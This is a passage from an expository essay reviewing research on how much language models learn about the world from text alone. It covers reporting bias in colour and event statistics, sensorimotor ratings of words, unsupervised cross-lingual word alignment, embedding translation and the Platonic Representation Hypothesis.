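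The real bias is stronger than in this example. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. If 95% of the bananas that writers had in mind were yellow and the rest were green, the writers must have been about 80 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one.

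A reader can't infer writers' habits from the counts alone. If only 49% of bananas were yellow and writers mentioned every colour equally often, the text could contain the same 95 mentions of yellow and 100 of green. The reader therefore needs other sentences that show what writers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme list several types. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, "Both my legs hurt" that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" that people normally sleep at least daily. "The bananas were still green" would help in the same way, because "still" implies that green bananas later change colour. But "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies only that pencils aren't always blue.

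So recovering the world from text can require a model of the people who wrote it. The world-model and writer-model positions depend on each other here, because the reader can't correct the counts without knowing the habit, and the habit makes sense only if yellow is the normal colour.

A language model, however, is trained to predict what people write, not to report how many bananas are yellow. When a sentence is about to mention a banana's colour, the best prediction in this example is "green", with a probability of 51%. The actual share of yellow bananas, 95%, matters only where the wording depends on it, as in "most bananas are". A model that gives "green" a high probability in the first sentence is therefore predicting correctly, and only sentences of the second type show whether it knows the normal colour.

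### Common events and typical colours

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to estimate how often people do things such as breathe, eat and die. They compared these frequencies with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to the matching verbs in phrases like "The person is". The models were further from the estimated frequencies than simple counts from web text were. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 2.94 for the counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did, and BERT's most likely completion of "The person is" was "killed".

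This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores for completions of "The person is" don't measure how often things happen. If a model treats those words as the start of a news report, it may well be right to predict a death. Shwartz and Choi accept that the scores aren't frequencies, but point out that researchers often treat them as a measure of plausibility.

They also tested whether the networks could use the kind of sentence that reveals a writer's expectations. The networks had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. They got at most 61% right, when always choosing the more common answer would have scored 55%. Adding sentences with phrases such as "yet, for some reason" usually made the results worse. One network rated it plausible that a cook who had run out of onions would, for some reason, not have watering eyes. It had connected onions with tears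 but ignored the "not", and a network that does this can't learn much about what writers expect from a sentence such as "the glass didn't break".

Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with text. In the digitised books, a colour word preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. The colour mentioned most often in the books matched the one people chose for only 43.9% of the 198 objects with one typical colour. Language models did no better, and their answers correlated more with the book counts (0.63) than with human judgment (0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone is inherently limited.

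That conclusion soon looked premature. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the same test on larger models that had also learned only from text. They gave the models five worked examples and then a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table gives the share of the 198 single-colour objects whose colour each method got right.

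| Method | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from digitised books | none | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, from Google | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Paik and colleagues gave GPT-2 an easier version of the test by trying ten phrasings for each object and keeping the best result, so the true gap is probably larger. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of the largest PaLM model's mistakes and judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be clearly wrong. Across all 521 objects, the largest models also agreed more with people than with the counts.

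How the large models managed this is less clear. Liu and colleagues counted only colours written directly before an object, so the models may have remembered longer passages that state the normal colour outright. Or they may have learned that writers say different things after "most" than when they describe a single banana, and a reader needs to know such habits to correct the counts. The worked examples raised the largest PaLM model's score from 53.0% to 80.8%, perhaps because they made it clear that the text was listing typical colours rather than telling a story.

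Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. They trained a small classifier on up to 311 of the objects and tested it on the others. Its answers correlated with human judgment at 0.64 when it used CLIP's representations and at about 0.55 when it used those of the text-only models. Pictures helped models of that size, but the later results show that text contains enough information to learn most typical colours if the network is large enough to use it.

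### Touch, taste and movement

Every typical colour in that test has a common name. Words convey some other things less well. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) lists three that text tends to leave out: exact quantities such as speeds and forces, events that happen at the same time, and what a person perceives from the inside. The paper doesn't test this list, but other researchers have compared what models and people associate with the senses.

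In the largest of these studies, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, large or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images.

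The table gives the number of scales on which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| | Training data | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

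The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, didn't match people on any of the eleven sensory and movement scales. GPT-4 matched people on six, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people link most closely with sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains across scales, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

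Images may not explain all of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 in matching people's sensory ratings. The models differ in other ways too, and Xu and colleagues warn that the effect of images is hard to isolate. People's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for sight, and pictures presumably contain little information about how things taste. Yet GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Some of that improvement probably came from something else, such as more text or a larger network. Gemini also had images, but it didn't match people on any sensory scale.

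Even perfect ratings wouldn't answer the grounding objection, because a model could correctly rate roses as something people experience by smell without having any idea what a rose smells like. But a correct rating only requires knowing that people smell roses, which plenty of people write about, so the failures are harder to blame on the limits of language. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is the weakest area either because people describe their movements less often, which would be reporting bias again, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

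More recent models come closer to human ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 of them, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including touch, taste or smell, movement and space. Larger models did better. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people.

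The researchers got a very different result when they gave the models abstract nouns and asked what came to mind. People's answers often involved feelings and states of mind, while the models gave more word associations. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared how often each category came up for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the correlation between groups of people was 0.97. Larger models weren't reliably better. In a second experiment with different words, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.91.

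The leading models were also trained on images, so these results can't show what text alone teaches. They do suggest that scale mostly closes the gap between models and people when a question names a specific quality. When a question leaves open what to mention, the models' answers still differ from people's, and look more like what somebody might write about a word than like a person's experience of it.

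### Different worlds behind the same text

Alaswad and colleagues describe text as a lossy projection of the state of the world, and think the way forward is to infer the hidden states behind it and how they change. One of their examples is "He dropped the glass, and it shattered." A model of the scene would have an intact glass in a hand, then a release, then broken glass on the floor. But the sentence fits both a wine glass falling onto tiles and a tumbler dropped by a clumsy waiter, and they argue that more data may never fully remove this kind of ambiguity.

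Their equation for how text arises includes the state of the world but not the writer, so it doesn't distinguish distortion from omission. A reader who works out a writer's habits can undo some of the distortion they cause, as in the banana example, but may not be able to recover what the writer left out.

They also claim that language records causes, sequences and intentions reliably, but quantities and perception poorly. The second half of this claim fits the ratings of the two text-only models fairly well. The first half needs qualifying, because people often leave out effects that are certain to follow and mention those that are not, such as a dropped glass breaking.

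Alaswad and colleagues invented a game in which players take turns to double or halve one of a row of numbers, and had a language model turn the written rules into a simulator. A simple program that had practised for 30,000 games in the simulator then beat GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, winning about 79% of games to their 11%. But the experiment doesn't test what text leaves out, because the text contained all the rules and the models saw the current board on every turn. The models, which are now old, lost track of totals and planned badly, and unlike the program, they had not practised. Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment illustrative and say it doesn't prove any inherent limit of language models.

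Bayes' rule gives a clearer way to tell which ambiguities more text can resolve. For two possible worlds, *w*₁ and *w*₂:

P(*w*₁ | text) / P(*w*₂ | text) = [P(*w*₁) / P(*w*₂)] × [P(text | *w*₁) / P(text | *w*₂)]

The last fraction is how many times more likely the text is in one world than in the other. If we compare the world where 95% of bananas are yellow with the one where 49% are and writers mention all colours equally, the fraction is 1 for the colour counts alone, so the counts don't change the reader's initial opinion. But a sentence like "the bananas were still green" is more likely in the first world, and a few thousand such sentences would settle which world the text came from.

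For some pairs of worlds, every possible text is equally likely in both. Imagine an exact mirror image of our world, in which people's hearts are on the other side of their bodies and they call that side "left". They would write exactly the same sentences as we do about hearts, gloves and driving in France. Someone who had learned everything from text could picture either world and still answer every written question correctly, and more reading would not help them tell which world was theirs. A single photograph with somebody's left hand labelled would.

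## Matching two languages without a dictionary

Most of the world is less symmetrical than left and right, which can help a reader who knows only text. If English and Spanish speakers write about the same world, the word for cats should be close to the word for dogs and far from the word for cars in both languages. Someone who knew the distances between words within each language might then be able to match the vocabularies without a dictionary, which is called unsupervised alignment.

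### Three words

Suppose that in English "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, "cat" and "car" are 4 apart, and "dog" and "car" are 5 apart. A foreign language has three words, *p*, *q* and *r*, where *p* and *q* are 5 apart, *q* and *r* are 1 apart, and *p* and *r* are 4 apart. Only one of the six ways to pair the words preserves these distances. "Cat" is 1 and 4 from the other two words, and so is *r*. "Dog" is 1 and 5 from the others, like *q*, and "car" is 4 and 5 from the others, like *p*.

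Suppose that "cat" and "dog" are both 4 away from "car", and that *q* and *r* are both 4 away from *p*. Then *p* still has to be "car", but *q* and *r* have the same distances, 1 and 4, so either could be "cat". Measuring more precisely wouldn't help, because the triangle is symmetrical. A fourth word could tell them apart, such as a word for milk that is closer to "cat" than to "dog".

Larger vocabularies have fewer exact ties, but they are much harder to search. Ten words have 45 distances and about 3.6 million possible pairings, and nobody could try every pairing of a real vocabulary. Real distances also never agree exactly, so a program has to look for the best overall fit. It can fail because the two geometries differ so much that the correct pairing isn't the best fit, or because the correct pairing fits best but the program doesn't find it.

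A program called VecMap starts much like the three-word example. As Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) explain in *IsoVec*, it takes the most frequent words of each language, 4,000 by default, and lists how similar each one is to the others in its language. It provisionally pairs the words whose lists are most alike, then improves the pairing over many rounds.

### Turning one vocabulary onto another

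In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever reported that word embeddings have similar structures in different languages, even ones as far apart as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known word pairs to learn how to map one language onto the other. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this with no known pairs.

They started with word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, which gave each of the 200,000 most frequent words a list of 300 numbers. This training depends on how the vectors relate to each other, not on the direction the whole set points, so two languages' vocabularies could have the same shape but be turned differently. In the first three-word example, dog, cat and car lie in that order on a straight line. The foreign words *q*, *r* and *p* also lie in that order on a line, but it may point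 another way. Turning the first line until its points land on those of the second matches each word with its translation.

Finding the right rotation is difficult with 300 dimensions and no known word pairs. Conneau and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains two programs against each other. One program rotates the English vectors. The other, the discriminator, receives a vector and classifies it as Spanish or rotated English. The first program adjusts the rotation to make the discriminator fail. When the rotation is right, the two sets of points overlap and the discriminator can only guess. If the line in the small example is the wrong way round, its ends still coincide with the ends of the other line but its middle points don't, and the discriminator can learn to detect the mismatch. Conneau and colleagues kept the mapping close to a pure rotation (or reflection) so that it preserved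 the distances between English words. They showed the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words because the vectors of rare words are less reliable.

This gives a rough alignment, which the next step refines. The program takes frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages and treats them as a provisional dictionary. If *X* holds the English vectors of these pairs and *Y* the Spanish ones, it looks for the rotation *W* that makes the total squared distance between *WX* and *Y* as small as possible. Mathematicians call this the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix *YX*ᵀ into a rotation *U*, a stretch Σ and another rotation *V*ᵀ, so that *YX*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer:

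*W* = *UV*ᵀ

The last step deals with hubs. In spaces with many dimensions, some words end up as near neighbours of a great many others, and a program that always chooses the nearest word translates too many things as the same few hubs. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this by scoring each candidate as

score = 2 cos(*Wx*, *y*) − *r*(*Wx*) − *r*(*y*)

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and *r* is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose "cat" has a similarity of 0.60 to the Spanish "animal", a hub whose average is 0.55, and 0.55 to "gato", whose average is 0.40. "Animal" is nearer. But leaving out *r*(*Wx*), which is the same for both, "animal" scores 1.20 − 0.55 = 0.65 and "gato" scores 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70, so the program chooses "gato".

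Without a dictionary, it is also hard to know which training run has worked. Conneau and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words and measured how similar they were, on average, to their supposed translations. This average rose and fell with the true accuracy, so they could choose the best version without any correct answers.

They then tested 1,500 English words per language. The table gives the percentage for which the method's first choice out of 200,000 words was a correct translation, and the percentage when the same Procrustes step used a dictionary of 5,000 words.

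| From English to | No dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

For the closest languages, the dictionary made no real difference. For Russian and Chinese it helped, but the scores were still far below those for French, so the geometries must match less well. The Esperanto scores are too low because the test dictionary often left out a word's other meanings. Conneau and colleagues translated word by word an Esperanto sentence about talking to a neighbour over a fence, and the result began "sorry sometimes speaks with my neighbor across the barrier". The method had translated the word for "I" as "sorry". Translating "fence" as "barrier" is a more sensible mistake, since the method uses only which words are close together.

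### Distant languages and mismatched text

English, French, Spanish and German have much in common, and Wikipedia covers similar subjects in all of them. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method under less favourable conditions. They compared it with a version that starts from words, many of them names, that are spelled identically in both languages.

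| From English to | No known pairs | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The method failed completely on Finnish, Estonian and Greek. Finnish and Estonian nouns have more than ten grammatical cases, so a single English noun corresponds to many word forms, and Søgaard and colleagues suspected that this changed the geometry of the word vectors. To check whether the Finnish corpus was too small, they trained on one of 1.7 billion words, about as large as the English one, and accuracy was still zero. Between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, the method reached 29.6%.

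But a complete failure doesn't mean the geometries have nothing in common. Starting from a set of identical words brought Greek to 43%, which couldn't happen if there were no match to find. Even without known pairs, about one run in ten for each of these three languages did as well as Turkish. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, likewise attribute zero scores for pairs such as English and Japanese to a starting point too poor for the refinement to work. Much of the failure therefore comes from the search, and the rest comes from the geometry, since even with identical words to start from, Finnish scored only about a third as high as Spanish.

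The corpora mattered as much as the languages. Søgaard and colleagues trained word vectors on 1.1 million sentences each from European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish vectors aligned well when both came from the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed.

Changing the algorithm had the same effect. The vectors in these experiments came from skip-gram, which learns by predicting the neighbours of a word. When Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, the score for English and Spanish fell from 81.9% to zero. The CBOW vectors agreed with people's judgments of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram ones did, so they weren't noticeably worse on their own.

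### How much of the mismatch comes from small corpora

Languages unlike English also tend to have less text online, so studies like these can easily confuse the effects of linguistic difference and scarce data. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tried to separate the two by training Spanish vectors on samples of Wikipedia no bigger than those of less-resourced languages and aligning them with English. Their mapping started from a dictionary of translations, so a low score couldn't be the result of failing to find the first few word pairs.

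They scored each alignment by how high up its list the right translation came, with 1 meaning always first. Using the full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.757 and Basque 0.466. The gap of 0.291 shrank as they made the two languages' corpora more alike:

| | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of the same size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same size and similar topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
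| Also with word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The last step, removing the endings, halved the gap, but only because Spanish did worse. Basque did not improve, so this is weak evidence that its grammar had made it harder to align. The result for Quechua is clearer. On a sample the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, about 400,000 words, Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. Spanish with that little text is as hard to align as Quechua, though this doesn't show how well Quechua would do with as much text as Spanish has.

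Their best evidence comes from aligning English with English, where any mismatch must come from the training because the languages are identical. To get a perfect score, Vulić and colleagues needed a million sentences in the smaller corpus for frequent words and five million for rarer words, which is more than most small languages have on Wikipedia. The geometries also became more alike the longer training lasted, even after the translation scores had stopped improving. They conclude that small corpora and too little training explain most, but not all, of the failures that earlier researchers had blamed on differences between languages.

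This supports the idea that text reflects a shared structure, since the structure becomes clearer with more text. But the arrangement of the vectors also depends on the training objective. Marchisio and colleagues added a term to the objective that favours vectors arranged like the English ones. With no known word pairs, matching accuracy rose from 13.2% to 14.2% for Bengali and from 12.6% to 14.0% for Ukrainian. The gains are small, but the text was the same, so some of the mismatch came from how the algorithm arranged the vectors.

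### When translation without parallel text is possible

These methods assume that the two vocabularies have nearly the same shape, which would be a bold assumption for a non-human language. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether people could translate sperm whale clicks into English. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, they study when unsupervised translation is possible. They assume only that a correct translation would sound plausible in English, not that whales talk about the same things as people.

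The translator tries different ways of translating a large set of texts and keeps the one whose results a language model rates most plausible. Such a model already rates "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". Suppose a translator always renders the word for "reef" as "ocean basin". A single sentence about coming back from the ocean basin sounds fine. But the same translator will eventually put sea turtles there, where they don't live, and such mistakes add up over many texts. The language model can rate these translations as less plausible because it has learned about turtles from text.

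One of their two mathematical models treats each language as a set of facts about which animals eat which. In their example, the English facts are that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids, which are small crustaceans. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it should mean "eat". Only one animal eats its own kind, so "siarc" is "shark". Sharks also eat "eog", so it is "salmon", and "bennog", which salmon eat, must be "herring". The words can be matched even though no Welsh sentence mentions mysids.

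For random sets of facts of this kind, they prove that the translator's error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

*n* is the number of things mentioned in the English facts, *r* the number mentioned in the other language, *d* the average number of facts about each thing, and *m* the number of sentences the translator sees. α measures how far the two sets of facts agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). More sentences shrink the second term but not the first. The first term comes from ambiguities like the one with "cat" and "dog", where several pairings fit equally well. It falls as *d* rises, because more facts about each thing leave fewer such ties. If α drops by half, *d* must be four times as large to make up for it.

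Their second model assumes that the laws of nature make the same statements nonsense in both languages. For example, "I died 3 times tomorrow" is as implausible from a whale as from a person. The model assumes no structure in the other language. Here too, translation gets easier as the language gets richer, provided the translator is simple compared with the language.

The proofs show that there is enough information to find the translation, but not that a program could find it in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on invented languages, and the one used for the first model had ten things in it. The random facts are also a simplification, since real facts come in patterns that may create more ties. Goldwasser and colleagues admit that it would be hard to know if a translation had succeeded. Two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation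 natural, which is roughly the situation of Bender and Koller's octopus while A only wants to chat.

### Translating between text models

The same idea works on modern text models, which give an embedding to a whole passage instead of one word. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's without any passage that both have processed. They embedded a million short passages with one model and a million different ones with the other, all from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

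Vec2vec maps the embeddings of both models into a shared space and back out. Like the method of Conneau and colleagues, it trains discriminators to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. Three further rules preserve the meaning: (1) an embedding sent into the shared space and straight back should come out unchanged, (2) so should an embedding translated into the other model's space and back, and (3) passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards. When Jha and colleagues tested these parts on one pair of models, removing either the second or the third rule lowered the accuracy from 91% to zero.

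They then translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether each one landed closer to the right passage than to any of the other 8,191 in its batch. This happened for 82% to 100% of passages when the two models were built on different underlying networks. Models that shared an underlying network were a weak test, because their embeddings were so similar that they needed almost no translation. Matching the distances directly, as in the three-word puzzle but on a large scale, got almost no passages right for unrelated models, even when both had embedded the same passages.

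On text unlike the training data, accuracy for unrelated models ranged from 53% to 100% on tweets and from 1% to 60% on medical records. Training was unreliable. In one test with a pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem with simple linear transformations instead of a deep network.

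Jha and colleagues point out that someone who stole a database of embeddings could use the method to recover information about the documents. They call the shared space universal, but their conjecture covers only networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. All their models learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, and in these experiments all of them embedded English written by people. The compatibility of their embeddings is evidence of how much the text constrains the networks, but it can't show whether the constraint comes from the world or from the people who wrote about it.

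### A shared world, or shared writers, topics and algorithms

Two vocabularies could match because both languages describe the same world, which contains cats and cars whatever language people speak. They could also match because their speakers have similar bodies and interests, so they often write about food and family and rarely about the smell of a fence post. Similar topics in the two corpora or similar algorithms could also produce a match.

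Topics and algorithms both matter. Using a dictionary, Conneau and colleagues got 44.9% for English and Italian with vectors trained on general web pages and 63.7% with vectors trained on Wikipedia. They attributed only about two points of this gain to a change in algorithm. They also aligned English with itself. Vectors from the same corpus matched perfectly when only the random starting numbers differed, but vectors from Wikipedia and from news reports matched less well, especially for rarer words. Humans wrote both corpora in English about the same world, so only the subject matter and the way people wrote about it could account for the difference.

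Different algorithms caused less trouble on one English corpus than they did for Søgaard and colleagues with English and Spanish. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard still thought the problem serious enough to call a paper *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018). Vec2vec has since aligned embeddings from networks that differ more, so the older failures may have come more from the search for an alignment than from the embeddings.

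A topic is a part of the world that people have chosen to write about, so shared topics aren't really a rival explanation to a shared world. It is harder to say how much the match between two languages depends on those choices. Karkada and colleagues found that seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" arrange the months in a circle. Suppose that all the English text came from Britain and all the Spanish from Argentina. "December" would be associated with skiing and "diciembre" with the beach, so a program that relied on the seasons would translate "December" as "junio", even though both groups of writers had described the same planet accurately. In practice, words such as "Christmas" would probably correct the match, but only because the two groups share that custom too.

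The world-model and writer-model positions both predict that human languages will match, so a successful match doesn't favour either one. It also doesn't answer the grounding objection, because someone who knew neither language would be no better off than Harnad's dictionary reader.

To separate these explanations, an experiment must vary one factor at a time. The algorithm is the easiest to check. Shuffling all the words of the Spanish corpus keeps the algorithm and every word's frequency the same but destroys the relations between words, so any remaining accuracy would come from something other than what the text describes. An experiment can match topics by using articles on the same subjects that aren't translations of one another, as Vulić and colleagues did for Spanish and Basque.

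Separating the influence of the world from that of its writers is much harder, because every human corpus reflects both. A simulation could do it, using two artificial societies whose members describe their surroundings in invented languages. In one condition, the societies would live in the same place but have different senses and goals. In the other, they would have the same senses and goals but live in places where different things are true. If the vocabularies matched only in the first condition, the match would depend on the facts, and if they matched only in the second, it would depend on the speakers. Goldwasser and colleagues' α can't distinguish these two explanations, because it measures only how far the two sets of facts agree, not why.

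Real languages that people didn't make would be a better test than invented ones. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies unsupervised translation to codes that AI agents develop as they learn to cooperate. These agents have no bodies and no hunger, although people choose what the agents see and what their goals are. Whale communication would be a better test still, if anyone could collect enough of it. Camera images are the most practical substitute because they record things that nobody thought worth mentioning, even if a person chose where to point the camera.

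## Comparing what text models and image models learn

Images are also a projection of the world, but they leave out different things than text does. If a network trained only on images and a network trained only on text represent things in similar ways, habits of writing can't fully explain the similarity, and text must contain at least the structure that the two networks share.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this similarity is growing, and that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the real things. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and larger networks are supposed to recover more of the world outside the cave.

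### Counting shared neighbours

The positions in an image model's embeddings don't correspond to those in a text model's, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the *k* nearest neighbours in each model and measured what share of them the two models had in common. The score for *n* items is the average:

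score = (1/*n*) × Σ (number of item *i*'s neighbours that both models pick) / *k*

Suppose *k* is 3 and one of the pictures shows a fox. The image model's nearest pictures are a wolf, a dog and a heap of orange leaves, while the language model's nearest captions are about a wolf, a dog and a henhouse. Two of the three match, so the fox scores 0.67. For a sunset, the nearest pictures are a bonfire, a beach and a peach, and the nearest captions are about a sunrise, a beach and a honeymoon. Only the beach matches, so the sunset scores 0.33. The average for the two items is 0.5.

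The real test used *k* = 10, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance. Language models that predicted text better also matched the image models better, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for a network that has to handle many tasks, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also gives a proof for an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one picture and one piece of text, and either is enough to identify the event. Any two events then appear together as often in pictures as in text.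 Some training methods make the similarity of two embeddings match the pair's pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence behind the circle of months. In this world, those methods produce the same arrangement of embeddings from pictures as from text.

Real captions break the one-to-one assumption, because many different pictures fit the words "a bowl of fruit". Huh and colleagues accept this and add that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They expect agreement between the models to be limited by the information that text and images share. In a first test, more detailed captions matched the pictures better.

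### Correcting for the size of the networks

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, which is how many numbers each embedding contains. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities in a collection at once, and they show a resemblance between two sets of random embeddings if the embeddings are long and the items few. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

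To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score *t* that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the real score so that *t* became zero and a perfect match stayed at 1:

corrected score = (score − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

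A global score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 then becomes 0.14, and so does a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a language model with an image model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which items are near each other, but not in how far apart the items are. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

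### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The correction removes agreement due to chance, but which items count as near also depends on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the closest match to a car may be a tractor, and two models can agree on the tractor because there is nothing better. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026) by looking for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With more cars to choose from, an image model might pick one photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make.

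For one typical pair of models, the score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. At *k* = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would give, but it means the models share less than one neighbour in a hundred. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as the same photo cropped slightly differently. The measure doesn't always produce such a drop, since two language models or two image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

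The agreement did hold when *k* grew with the collection and stayed at 1% of its size. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, a group closer to "vehicles" than to "this car". Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test had measured broad agreement too, as had the near neighbours that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation also depends on the data that researchers put through the model.

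Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models keep moving closer to image models as they become more able. When they measured ability by scores on tests of science, maths, general knowledge or logic, the newer models did not follow the earlier trend. The old trend line predicted their agreement with image models less accurately than their average agreement did. When the researchers measured ability by how well the models predict text, the trend partly continued, with an R² of 0.49. They give this result less weight because recent models are close to the ceiling on such tests, but it bears most directly on Sutskever's claim, which is about prediction. The trend vanished among a million items with *k* fixed at 10.

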